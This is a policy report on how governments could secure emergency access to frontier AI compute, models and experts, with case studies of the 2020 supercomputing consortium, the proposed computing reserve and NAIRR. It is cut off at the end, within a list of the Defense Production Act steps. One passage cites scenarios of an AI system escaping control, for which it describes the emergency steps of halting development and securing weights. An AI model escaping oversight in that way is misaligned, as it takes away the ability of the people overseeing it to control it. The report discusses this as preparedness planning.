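# Standing Emergency Access to Frontier AI Compute, Models and Expertise

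## What emergency access to AI involves

Standing emergency access to AI is an arrangement, made in advance, that lets a government call on private companies' computing power, AI models and specialist staff within hours or days of a crisis. Governments seek these arrangements because they own little of what they would need. A handful of companies, most of them American, develop the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and those companies and a few cloud providers hold most of the chips that can run them.

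An emergency access arrangement may be a purchase contract with an emergency clause, a law that gives officials priority over other customers, a list of experts who have agreed to serve, or a promise to show officials new models early. Access counts as standing when the contracts, security clearances, technical connections and contacts exist before the crisis and people use them routinely. Someone must then activate the arrangement by deciding that the emergency has begun and that the special terms apply.

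### The first 72 hours of an attack

Cyberattack is the easiest example because a milder version is already under way. In the autumn of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups began using agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses AI agents to carry out the successive stages of a break-in. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators (CISA, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns against several infrastructure sectors worldwide (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Canadian officials said that in some incidents they handled, attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three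 hours after choosing the target (Greig, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). At that pace, an attacker could get into two dozen organisations in 72 hours even by attacking them one at a time, and AI agents can attack several at once.

Hospitals and power companies also had cybersecurity incidents in the autumn, although it is not clear that AI played a part in the best-known cases. In October the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, as the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients and Close Clinics* (2026). In November the Japanese power company JERA disclosed a hack.

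Suppose that the next wave is worse, and that over one weekend AI-assisted attackers get into several hundred hospitals, water utilities and electricity distributors in one country. In the first 72 hours its government would need:

- A picture of the damage. Analysts have to read logs from hundreds of networks. A model can do much of that quickly, provided somebody has already settled whether it may see hospital and utility data.
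- The flaw that the attackers are using, if it is a new one. Developers restrict this kind of work most tightly on the models that are best at it, so officials would need accounts with the restrictions eased.
- Repairs, and somewhere to test them. A bad patch to a dialysis machine or a pump controller can do the attackers' job for them.
- Enough computing power to do all this for every victim at once, through the night.
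- People who know the models and people who know the equipment, on the same call.
- Help from the companies whose models the attackers may themselves be using, which can search their records and close accounts. (If the attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, there are no accounts to close.)

CISA's advice includes very little of this. The new frameworks exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets, so the agency tells organisations to patch promptly, take systems off the open internet, tighten logins and divide their networks. A country whose hospitals had taken these measures would need much less help in an emergency, and no emergency contract with an AI company can replace these measures.

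The case for AI help is that there are too few incident responders for the number of victims. For *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 per cent. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Wiz, Google's cloud security company, said requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled. In the imagined weekend, several hundred more victims would call at once, and models can multiply how much the few available responders get done.

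### Compute, models and expertise

AI needs compute, meaning specialised chips, data centres and running time. Cloud providers sell much of it months or years ahead, and developers use what they hold to serve customers and train their next models, so it is not left idle for use in a crisis. Using invented but reasonable figures, responding to the weekend attack could take 6,400 chips. If 500 affected organisations each need 80 AI agents, the total is 40,000 agents, and if one eight-chip server can run 50 of them, the government needs 800 servers. The largest AI data centres hold more than a hundred thousand chips.

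The chips exist, but the difficulty is deciding whose work has to stop. Pausing a training run only delays the developer, since engineers can resume it from a saved copy. Cutting off commercial users might cut off hospitals, and nobody wants to be sorting critical users from the rest during an emergency. A government that wanted to train a new model or run very large simulations would displace far more work.

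Access to a model comes in several forms, and they differ in who holds the off switch.

| Form | Who runs the model | What the government controls | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer or its cloud provider | Its own requests, and what it does with the answers | The ability to change the model, enforce its rules and end the service |
| Dedicated copy on government systems | The government or a contractor | The hardware, the network and the data | Contract terms, updates and, usually, technical limits on opening or altering the model |
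| Weights | The government | Everything, including retraining and the removal of safeguards | Legal rights only |

A hosted service is the quickest to start, since an agency with an account can begin in minutes. But the agency has to send its data off-site, and the service stops if the connection fails or the developer withdraws it. A dedicated copy of the model can keep working when the outside connection is down, and officials can put classified material into it. Setting one up from scratch usually takes longer than a few days, because it requires finding suitable hardware, passing a security review and installing the software that runs the model.

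Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, give the fullest control, because whoever holds them can run the model without its developer, but they also bring the largest risk. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can "unrelease" weights once they leak. Each extra copy in an agency's data centre therefore adds a target for theft, and intruders were inside many agencies in the autumn of 2026. Any government can download the weights that some developers publish, so emergency access matters for models whose weights are unpublished.

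Expertise is the hardest of these resources to obtain once a crisis has begun. The shortage Reuters found was of incident responders, even though many firms train people for that work. The people who know why a particular frontier model fails at a particular task work mostly at one company, which also needs them in a crisis. Before they can help with anything sensitive, they need security clearances, which usually take weeks or months. Familiarity also matters, because an engineer who has never seen a water utility's control system is of limited use on the first day, as is a utility operator who has never worked with an AI agent. Anthropic, a leading developer, seems to have reached a similar view, since its October 2026 plan for critical infrastructure goes beyond giving defenders access to its models, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*.

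### From consent to compulsion

A government can get AI compute, models and expertise by asking, by paying or by ordering. Ordinary purchase depends most on the company's consent. The company sets its price and its usage policy (the contractual rules on what customers may do with its model), gives the government no priority over other customers, and may decline the sale. Under an advance agreement, the company consents once, before the crisis, to terms that take effect when the agreement is activated. It gives up some freedom to refuse later and can ask for something in return, perhaps a retainer or protection from lawsuits.

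Under the Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, a supplier that receives a rated order must fill it before its other customers' orders. The Act also gives officials the power of allocation, which lets them direct how companies distribute materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions. In a seizure, the government takes possession of the asset and runs it itself.

Commandeering means taking control of a company's assets, products or staff, or dictating the terms of their use, without its free consent. It begins somewhere in the middle of this scale, though the exact point is open to dispute. A rated order for a service the company already sells, at the usual price, looks like a way to be served before other customers. It looks more like commandeering if the order is for a model without its safeguards, which the company has never sold to anyone.

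Compulsion also works better for compute and models than for expertise, so a government needs more goodwill from companies the more it depends on their expertise. An official can order a data centre to free 800 servers and check by the afternoon that it has done so. Ordering a developer to keep a hosted model running is nearly as simple. But an order cannot make an engineer inventive, and a company that resents the order can do only what it requires and volunteer nothing, even when officials have asked the wrong question.

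Consent and compulsion are hard to separate in practice, since companies negotiate knowing what the government could do to them anyway. The US used both in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, asks developers to volunteer for a review that gives agencies 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect industry's compliance. Kelley's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration in June to lift the restriction on the model, partly because defenders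 needed to patch their networks. The government can use its power over a model to take it away from defenders as well as to give it to them, which is part of why some people fear close ties between the state and developers.

### Why prepare in advance

The general argument for preparing concerns speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. In their example, if the century after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have chosen his response to the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. Because people and procedures do not speed up along with technology, they suggest the effect is the same as if technology kept its usual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a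 day.

One of their footnotes gives a more concrete example. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency authorisation for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If so, a rule that nobody had changed beforehand delayed the meeting, even though everyone involved knew there was an emergency. Public procurement, data protection and security review have many similar rules.

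MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the point to officials' use of AI. Procurement rules and privacy concerns could leave political decision-makers without advanced AI at key moments, and officials who can use it may hesitate because they don't know or trust it. They therefore want governments to revise those rules, secure confidentiality agreements with the main developers for future models, and start training staff now. Since they wrote, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, also of June 2026, has directed US security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three-hour intrusions are enough to justify preparation, without the much more ambitious forecast of an intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse make.

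The developers have made the same plea. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others called on governments and companies to act immediately against AI-enabled threats (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Some signatories sell defensive tools, which is a reason to discount the tone, but events that autumn supported their warning.

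Wasil and colleagues recommend preparing written plans with triggers for an emergency response and contact details for the right people at AI companies, compute providers and security agencies. They also recommend regular drills and a clear division of work among agencies, because the government "may only have days or weeks" to respond.

The emergencies they have in mind differ from the weekend attack. They include an AI system that escapes control, a foreign power that steals a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. After signs of runaway AI progress, the government's task in the first 48 hours is to halt the system's development, secure its weights and gather experts. It would call the same people as in the weekend attack, but it would have to restrain the company whose help it needs.

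Plans and drills may not be enough without routine use, because access to AI goes out of date quickly. Developers replace their models several times a year, so a contract that names a particular model soon refers to an old one. Passwords and security approvals lapse, and listed contacts change jobs. An agency that uses the service every week finds and fixes these problems before an emergency. Its staff also learn what the model gets wrong, which they could not learn from a plan.

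Advice to the victims of attacks is similar. CISA tells organisations to rehearse their plans and to name in advance the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested" containment. The FBI goes further and wants containment to be automatic, with a human signing off on payments, as Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

These arguments rest on analogy and imagined scenarios, and they do not measure how many hours routine use would save. Routine use also has drawbacks, including expense and a growing dependence on a few suppliers. An agency could get some of the benefit from a small regular workload and a yearly drill.

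### The questions put to every case

Laws, programmes and proposals for emergency access differ so much in form that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

- What does the government obtain? It may be computing time, a hosted model, a dedicated copy, weights, people, or only advance information.
- How fast does it arrive, counting from the decision and including the security approvals?
- Who activates the arrangement, and under what stated conditions? An official who can declare an emergency alone and without giving reasons holds a different power from one who must satisfy a published test.
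- On what terms does the company provide its help? These include whether it may refuse, whether its usage policy still applies, and who may see the data.
- Who pays, both for the service itself and for the losses of the customers whose work it displaces?
- What ends it? An expiry date can return the servers to their former users and close the special accounts. Weights are harder to give back, because the company has no easy way to check that every copy is gone.

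## The 2020 supercomputing consortium and the proposed national computing reserve

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was a group of government agencies, companies and universities that gave researchers free time on their supercomputers during the pandemic. High-performance computing means running one large calculation across thousands of processors at once, and scientists use it to simulate systems such as molecules, storms and epidemics. The consortium is the closest the United States has come to really testing emergency access to computing. It went from an idea to a working service in under two weeks. In 2021 the White House published a plan for a permanent successor.

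### Formation in March 2020

*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an account by the people who ran the consortium, traces the idea to IBM, where researchers began discussing it with colleagues elsewhere on 11 and 12 March 2020. Many organisations were already offering help, but researchers who wanted computing time had to approach each one separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had invited coronavirus projects onto its machines on 5 March. Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits, and the Department of Energy was preparing to open its laboratories.

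Over the weekend of 14 March, IBM's Michael Rosenfield talked to the Energy Department's laboratories, which then ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. On 17 March Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the plan to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios brought in the Energy Department and assigned the plan to an official, who brought in NSF. By the end of the week NASA, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and two universities had joined. President Trump announced the consortium on Sunday 22 March, and its website opened the next day. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March, nine days after Gil approached the White House.

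The consortium's members agreed to a short statement of intent rather than a contract. Under it, they would provide machines and expertise free of charge, at their own risk and without liability to one another. Nobody invoked an emergency law, so this case is at the consent end of the scale from consent to compulsion.

The founding members' machines had a combined capacity of more than 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Within several months the consortium had 43 members, some in Europe and Asia. Together they had more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs AI models. The largest AI data centres of 2026 each hold at least twice as many chips, of much newer design.

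Those totals describe what the members owned, and researchers received only some of it. The consortium had no shared accounting system, so it is hard to establish how much they received. Brase and colleagues list the missing usage data among their regrets.

### How a request became a project

In the spring of 2020, many hospitals worried that if ventilators ran out, doctors might have to connect two patients to one machine. Lungs differ in how strongly they resist incoming air, so a setting that suits one patient can injure the other. Amanda Randles's group at Duke University wanted to simulate the airflow to work out how to split a ventilator safely, which took far more computing than a laboratory normally has.

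A group in that position submitted one application through a website NSF already used to allocate supercomputer time. The group had to explain the likely benefit to the pandemic response, its method, why it needed high-performance computing, its experience with such computing, and how much machine time it needed. Scientists from many organisations then reviewed the proposal for merit.

Proposals that passed went to a matching committee of representatives from the members offering machines. Applicants could ask for a system they already knew. Otherwise, the committee looked for one that suited the job. Randles's group got time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

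Next the researchers had to open an account with the host under its usual procedures. This was the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. Host staff prioritised these requests, and the step typically took a day or two, although the organisers had expected it to be slow. The committee member from the host organisation helped the researchers through it. Nine affiliated organisations, including the software companies MathWorks and SAS, offered expertise and services to help projects start quickly and run efficiently.

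Researchers were expected to publish what they found. The Duke group also used its simulations to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation.

### Results

By late 2021 the consortium had reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 papers, datasets and other products. Most of the visible successes were in basic science and the search for drugs. A University of Tennessee group under Jeremy Smith used an Energy Department supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds might work against the virus. Laboratory tests of these compounds identified three already approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious, and two compounds went into clinical trials. A group at Mount Sinai in New York ran 35 billion predictions to pick about ten pairs of drugs worth testing together. Researchers in San Diego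 built a model that forecast each county's need for hospital and intensive care beds, and California's health department put the model on its website.

Brase and colleagues describe the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". The projects closest to patients did worst because clinical groups had less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to get and came with restrictions, and the consortium had few links to the people treating patients or running the emergency response. Its leaders later wished they had worked from the start with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

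It is also unclear how many of these projects depended on the consortium. Some would presumably have found machine time anyway, since NSF had invited applications more than two weeks before the consortium opened. For those projects, the consortium added a single place to apply and a wider choice of machines.

### Why it could start so fast, and what it cost

The machines were already running, with staff who knew how to support outside scientists. The application system handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, so the organisers only had to adapt it. Many of the people involved had also worked together before. IBM had built both of the Energy Department's top supercomputers, and an IBM executive could reach the right laboratory managers over a weekend. This is good evidence that routine use makes emergency access faster, although nobody had designed these arrangements for a crisis.

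Members gave the machine time for free, but the consortium burdened its staff and scientists in other fields. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House plan for a successor, acknowledges a significant effect on the workloads of the staff who set up and ran the consortium. Scientists in other fields lost time on machines they normally used, and their projects ran late. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, saw a possible risk to the country's long-term competitiveness but did not quantify the delays. Without a figure, nobody can say whether the pandemic research was worth the work it displaced. That question would be much harder to avoid if the displaced users were paying customers.

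Working without formal agreements saved weeks in March 2020, but it also limited what the consortium could do for as long as it lasted. Because public and private machines were mixed together with no contracts to govern them, the consortium could support only open work that researchers were free to publish. This excluded companies with confidential research on treatments, and Brase and colleagues think the exclusion probably made the consortium less effective.

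The consortium also had no plan for how it would end, and it wound down gradually as applications dwindled. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) dates its projects to 2020–2022.

### The 2021 blueprint for a reserve

The council published its blueprint in October 2021. It compared the proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve with the US Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and crews that can assist the military in wartime, and with a similar scheme for airliners. Computing centres would do their ordinary work until a crisis, then turn over a large share of their machines and support staff.

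A permanent programme office would run the reserve. It would recruit members from government, universities, companies and non-profit organisations, sign agreements with them in advance, and keep an application and review process running between crises. The reserve's experts would be volunteers. After each crisis, the office would manage the return to normal work and record what went wrong.

The office would also draft criteria for activating the reserve in particular kinds of crisis and for deactivating it. A separate federal body, which the council did not name, would oversee the office and approve the policies for activating the reserve and allocating machines. If a crisis matched none of the prepared criteria, the office could ask that body to activate the reserve anyway. The blueprint sets no target time for making the machines available.

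The office would hold an exercise at least once a year. The council wanted it to test software and to help computing staff get to know the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and crisis managers who would use their machines. The second aim was a direct response to the consortium's weak links with hospitals and emergency agencies.

The council saw data as another weakness, so the office would settle data-sharing rules with agencies and companies before a crisis and give researchers secure ways to work with proprietary datasets. Light intellectual property terms would let companies bring confidential work. The council judged the consortium's restriction to fundamental research "inadequate for many of the most important" uses of a reserve, including cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, and defence.

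However, the blueprint also requires every applicant to have a plan for releasing data and code to the public domain. A team investigating an unpatched flaw in a pump controller could not do that without helping attackers. The council did not resolve the conflict between these two parts of its plan.

The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and a software platform to link the members' machines another $2 million. The largest expense was spare capacity, which it put at 20 per cent of an agency's annual investment in computing. NSF requested $137 million for advanced computing systems in *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of its budget request for fiscal 2025. A fifth of that is about $27 million a year from one agency.

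In ordinary times the agency would use the extra machines for its own research, so they would not sit idle. In return, its computing centres would commit "a much larger fraction" of their systems in an emergency. With the extra capacity, an emergency would therefore displace less ordinary research, but it would still displace some.

Before writing the blueprint, the White House asked the public for ideas and received seven responses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sent none in their own names. Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that members should not be able to opt out once the reserve needed a machine they had pledged. It also pointed out that the crisis itself might disable the reserve's machines, which is a serious possibility in a cyberattack. The council relied on incentives and advance commitments, and it proposed no penalty for a member that failed to deliver.

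### What became of the reserve

Very little of this exists, though the government opened a pilot programme office. *Manish Parashar Receives the 2024 CRA Distinguished Service Award*, a 2024 notice by Hazenbush, describes the reserve as being in a one-year pilot. In August 2024 the office helped to organise a tabletop exercise, in which twenty experts, mostly from government, discussed how people would act if liquefied natural gas spilled in the Chesapeake Bay or Mount Rainier erupted.

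*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity", and the participants had not yet agreed on its purpose. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, too many for the reserve to help with them all, but the reserve would rarely operate if it waited for another emergency like COVID-19. The participants also had not decided whether it should only support research or should help run the response, for example by planning evacuation routes.

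The worst obstacle was legal. Participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly with effort, but Cohen and Patel found that getting the authority to share them can take months even in a crisis and may require action by Congress or the president. Agencies that must publish their data also expected trouble working with agencies and companies that must keep theirs private. The consortium had largely avoided these problems by relying on voluntary contributions and open science, but a reserve that handled confidential work would face all of them.

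The exercise did not test how companies would behave, because its sponsor deferred private industry's participation to a later event. Staff from Google, Microsoft and IBM did attend a workshop on computing for emergency decisions in March 2025. More than three years after the blueprint, the SCI Institute's *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) still found "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve.

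In early 2026 the pilot office's official page, run by the federal computing research programme NITRD, listed the exercise and the workshop as the office's activities. It listed member agencies, including the Army, the Energy Department and NSF, but no computers, budget or agreements with companies. By then the office was comparing the reserve to the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies instead of to merchant ships. The government buys and stores a stockpile itself, whereas merchant ships belong to others and do commercial work in peacetime. The change suggests that the office had not decided which model it wanted.

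The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides a $7.8 billion request among twelve programme areas, none of which is the reserve. The council's executive chair is now Kratsios, the official who backed the consortium in 2020. NSF also had no line for the reserve among its major computing investments for fiscal 2025, but it requested $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to AI computing and used the consortium as a model for its rapid launch. Government Executive (2026) reported that this programme is becoming permanent. The government has paid for some staff, an exercise and a workshop for the emergency reserve, but there is no public sign that it has paid for the machines, the software platform or the spare capacity.

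### How far the case carries over to frontier AI

In 2020 the largest supercomputers were publicly owned, and their operators were already responsible for serving outside scientists. Officials could redirect the machines without asking a company. Most of the chips that run frontier models, however, belong to businesses.

For a short emergency, this may matter less than it seems. The imagined attack on hospitals and utilities needed 6,400 chips for 72 hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, they would cost about $1.8 million, less than a tenth of the cloud credits Google was offering in March 2020. A large company could donate that much, though it would still have to displace other customers. Companies would probably stop donating if the emergency lasted months or the government wanted to train its own model.

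The consortium's experience is less helpful on access to models. Its researchers borrowed hardware and usually supplied their own programs. In an AI emergency, the program would be the company's own model, which is its most valuable product and comes with safeguards and a usage policy that the government may want to change. The consortium's members did not have to negotiate over anything similar.

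Secrecy would also remove much of what made the consortium quick. Because the work was open, scientists from many institutions could review proposals without security clearances, and projects could run on almost any member's machine. In the weekend attack, a proposal might describe an unpatched flaw and the data might include patient records, so reviewers would need clearances and hosts would need secure systems. The developer would also want to know who would pay if its model wrote a patch that stopped a dialysis machine. The 2020 statement of intent dealt with members' liability to one another, not with claims from a hospital.

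Nine days was very fast for a pandemic that lasted years, but the imagined attack is over in three days. Taking a day or two just to open accounts would use up a third to two thirds of that time.

The consortium's most transferable lesson is that free access to the same machines helped groups that already knew how to use supercomputers far more than it helped clinicians. A water utility new to AI agents would be in much the same position as the clinicians, and extra chips would not help it much. A government with limited money might therefore do better to give responders accounts and training now than to buy a large reserve of hardware.

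In May 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of Congress to call for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators under government control. Lehane (2026) compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work soon after its release.

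Government-owned machines would solve part of the secrecy problem, and using them in an emergency would not displace commercial customers. The government would still need a company's permission to run its model. OpenAI has a financial interest in the proposal, since it sells models that would run on the new machines. Unlike oil, which keeps for decades, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep replacing them.

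Lehane did not mention the 2021 blueprint, but the letter cited a four-day-old New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. By comparison, the reserve's office and software platform would have cost $4 million a year.

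## The National AI Research Resource and other public computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of AI chips, models and datasets. NSF runs it with other agencies and with companies that donate part of what it offers. It works much like the 2020 consortium, but runs all year and accepts any research that involves AI. Since the government never built its emergency computing reserve, NAIRR and the Energy Department's supercomputers are the main public computing resources it could use in a crisis.

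### From the 2020 law to an operations centre

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, the Act directed NSF to set up a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible. In January 2023 the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing, or an average of $433 million a year. NSF requested $30 million for fiscal 2025, about 7 per cent of that annual average.

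In January 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. President Trump revoked the order a year later but kept the pilot, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lasting version. The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

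No law establishes NAIRR. The House Science Committee passed a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in 2024. Members reintroduced it in 2025, but it had not become law as of January 2026. NAIRR therefore depends on NSF's general powers and yearly budget, which makes it easy to adapt or cancel.

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award gives NAIRR a longer-lasting administration and pays for a website, training, user support and coordination with the organisations that supply the machines. It adds no chips, because NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the money to buy or operate the computers that researchers use, or to run competitions for new ones.

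Companies donate the rest. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers in January 2026 could apply for cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park and for hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Offers from Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Google were "on pause", as they had been in September 2025. Half of the six cloud contributors were therefore unavailable in an ordinary month, which is a poor sign for an arrangement that would have to work in an emergency.

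### How a researcher gets an allocation

An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, covering much the same points as the consortium's application. The estimate of how much computing the work needs matters a great deal. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) warns that reviewers are in effect grading a maths problem. One request it rates as excellent asks for 50,000 hours on Nvidia chips and 25,000 on another type of AI chip, for about 200 training runs.

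At least two reviewers read each proposal, in batches that close around the 15th of the month. A matching committee like the 2020 consortium's then assigns the machines and may grant less than requested or substitute a different machine. Applicants get a decision within three months. Opening accounts takes another one to three weeks, compared with a day or two in the consortium.

A newer option, the start-up project, gets a decision within two weeks. It offers a capped amount of computing on a single machine for up to three months, mainly so that researchers can run tests before requesting more.

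Federal, state and local agencies may also apply, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But NAIRR publishes each project's title, summary and leader on its website and requires researchers to share their results openly, which rules out confidential work, as the consortium's terms did. An emergency project would also need far more computing time than most applicants do. The imagined weekend attack takes 6,400 chips for 72 hours, or 460,800 chip-hours, about nine times the Nvidia time in that sample request.

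### Redirecting capacity in an emergency

NAIRR's published guidance contains no procedure for redirecting capacity in an emergency. Neither the instructions to applicants nor the duties NSF set for the operations centre give any official the job of suspending ordinary projects or admitting urgent ones. The policies of ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates some of the same machines, also lack such a procedure and exclude confidential work.

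| Route to public computing | Time to a decision | Provision for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, full proposal | Up to three months | None |
| NAIRR, start-up project | Two weeks | None |
| ACCESS, small and medium requests | Usually two weeks | None |
| ACCESS, largest requests | Reviewed twice a year | None |
| Energy Department's Leadership Computing Challenge | About four months after an annual deadline | A stated purpose, with no faster procedure |

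The Energy Department's Leadership Computing Challenge comes closest to standing emergency access. It allocates 10 to 30 per cent of the time on the department's main open-science supercomputers, and responding to national emergencies is one of its purposes. But the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 set a deadline of 26 January, with decisions due in late May and projects starting on 1 July. The programme used to be more flexible. In a presentation to its advisers, the Department of Energy (2009) invited proposals at any time of year and cited the computing time it had given the Army Corps of Engineers for storm-surge calculations after Hurricane Katrina.

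Laboratory directors probably have the quickest way to provide computing time in an emergency. NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, sets aside 10 per cent of its time as a director's reserve, according to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. A director could presumably give that time to an emergency project the same day.

Officials could redirect the Energy Department's machines, as they did in 2020, because the department owns them. NSF is less able to redirect the machines it pays for, because universities operate most of them. Neither agency's published allocation rules specify who would declare the emergency or whose work would stop, and the 2024 reserve exercise suggested that settling who has that authority could take months.

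### Public and commercial machines compared

Dahan and colleagues list the chips in each federally funded NAIRR machine. Five machines have Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, or a close relative of it:

456 + 608 + 136 + 80 + 80 = 1,360 chips

Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis to train its models, started work in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s:

100,000 ÷ 1,360 ≈ 74

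A single company's cluster therefore had about 74 times as many of these chips as the 1,360 NAIRR offered more than a year later, and NAIRR shares its chips with other programmes. Including every older Nvidia chip on the list raises NAIRR's total to about 3,500, but 472 of those are V100s, a model from 2017. The Texas centre planned about 4,000 newer chips for its next large machine, Horizon. Adding them to the 1,360 would cut the ratio to about 19, although companies have built much larger clusters since 2024.

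Training shows the gap more clearly. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading model of 2024. If NAIRR stopped everything else and gave all 1,360 chips to that one job, it would take:

31,000,000 ÷ 1,360 ÷ 24 ≈ 950 days

By then the model would be badly out of date.

The Energy Department has much larger machines. Three of them have roughly 147,000 AI-capable chips in total, more than Colossus had at its start: about 38,000 in Frontier at Oak Ridge, 64,000 in Aurora at Argonne and 45,000 in El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. But the machines are in three states and use three different chip designs, so they cannot work together as one training cluster. El Capitan mostly does classified work on nuclear weapons. Frontier's chips date from 2021, and each has less than half the peak speed of an H100 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI relies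 on.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into a single research platform for work on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. NSF has joined the effort, and the new NAIRR centre is meant to give university researchers access to it.

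In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In October it had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, an Argonne supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It had also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. The companies provide the hardware and capital for the AMD machines, Oak Ridge hosts them, and both sides share the computing power.

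Partnerships with companies could close much of the gap with commercial clusters, but they would also make public computing less public. If a company paid for part of a machine and runs its own work there, the government's right to use the whole machine in a crisis depends on the contract. Officials could ask for emergency priority while negotiating these partnerships, because it would be much harder to get once the companies no longer want things from the government such as sites, power and a prestigious customer.

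In an emergency, the agreements with developers may be more useful than the new chips. The o3 installation at Los Alamos shows that a developer will put a leading model on a government machine if the developer finds the terms acceptable, and staff who have installed one such model know how to install another.

### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

Joel Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the president could start a government-owned cloud without waiting for Congress to fund one. The proposal, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, is mainly meant to weaken the few companies that dominate cloud computing, but the same machines could also be used in a crisis.

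The plan has three parts:

- Title III of the Act lets the president buy materials and technology that are essential to national defence. The president would have to declare that AI chips qualify, that the market would not otherwise supply enough of them, and that buying them this way is the most practical option. Purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress. The president can waive these conditions in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.
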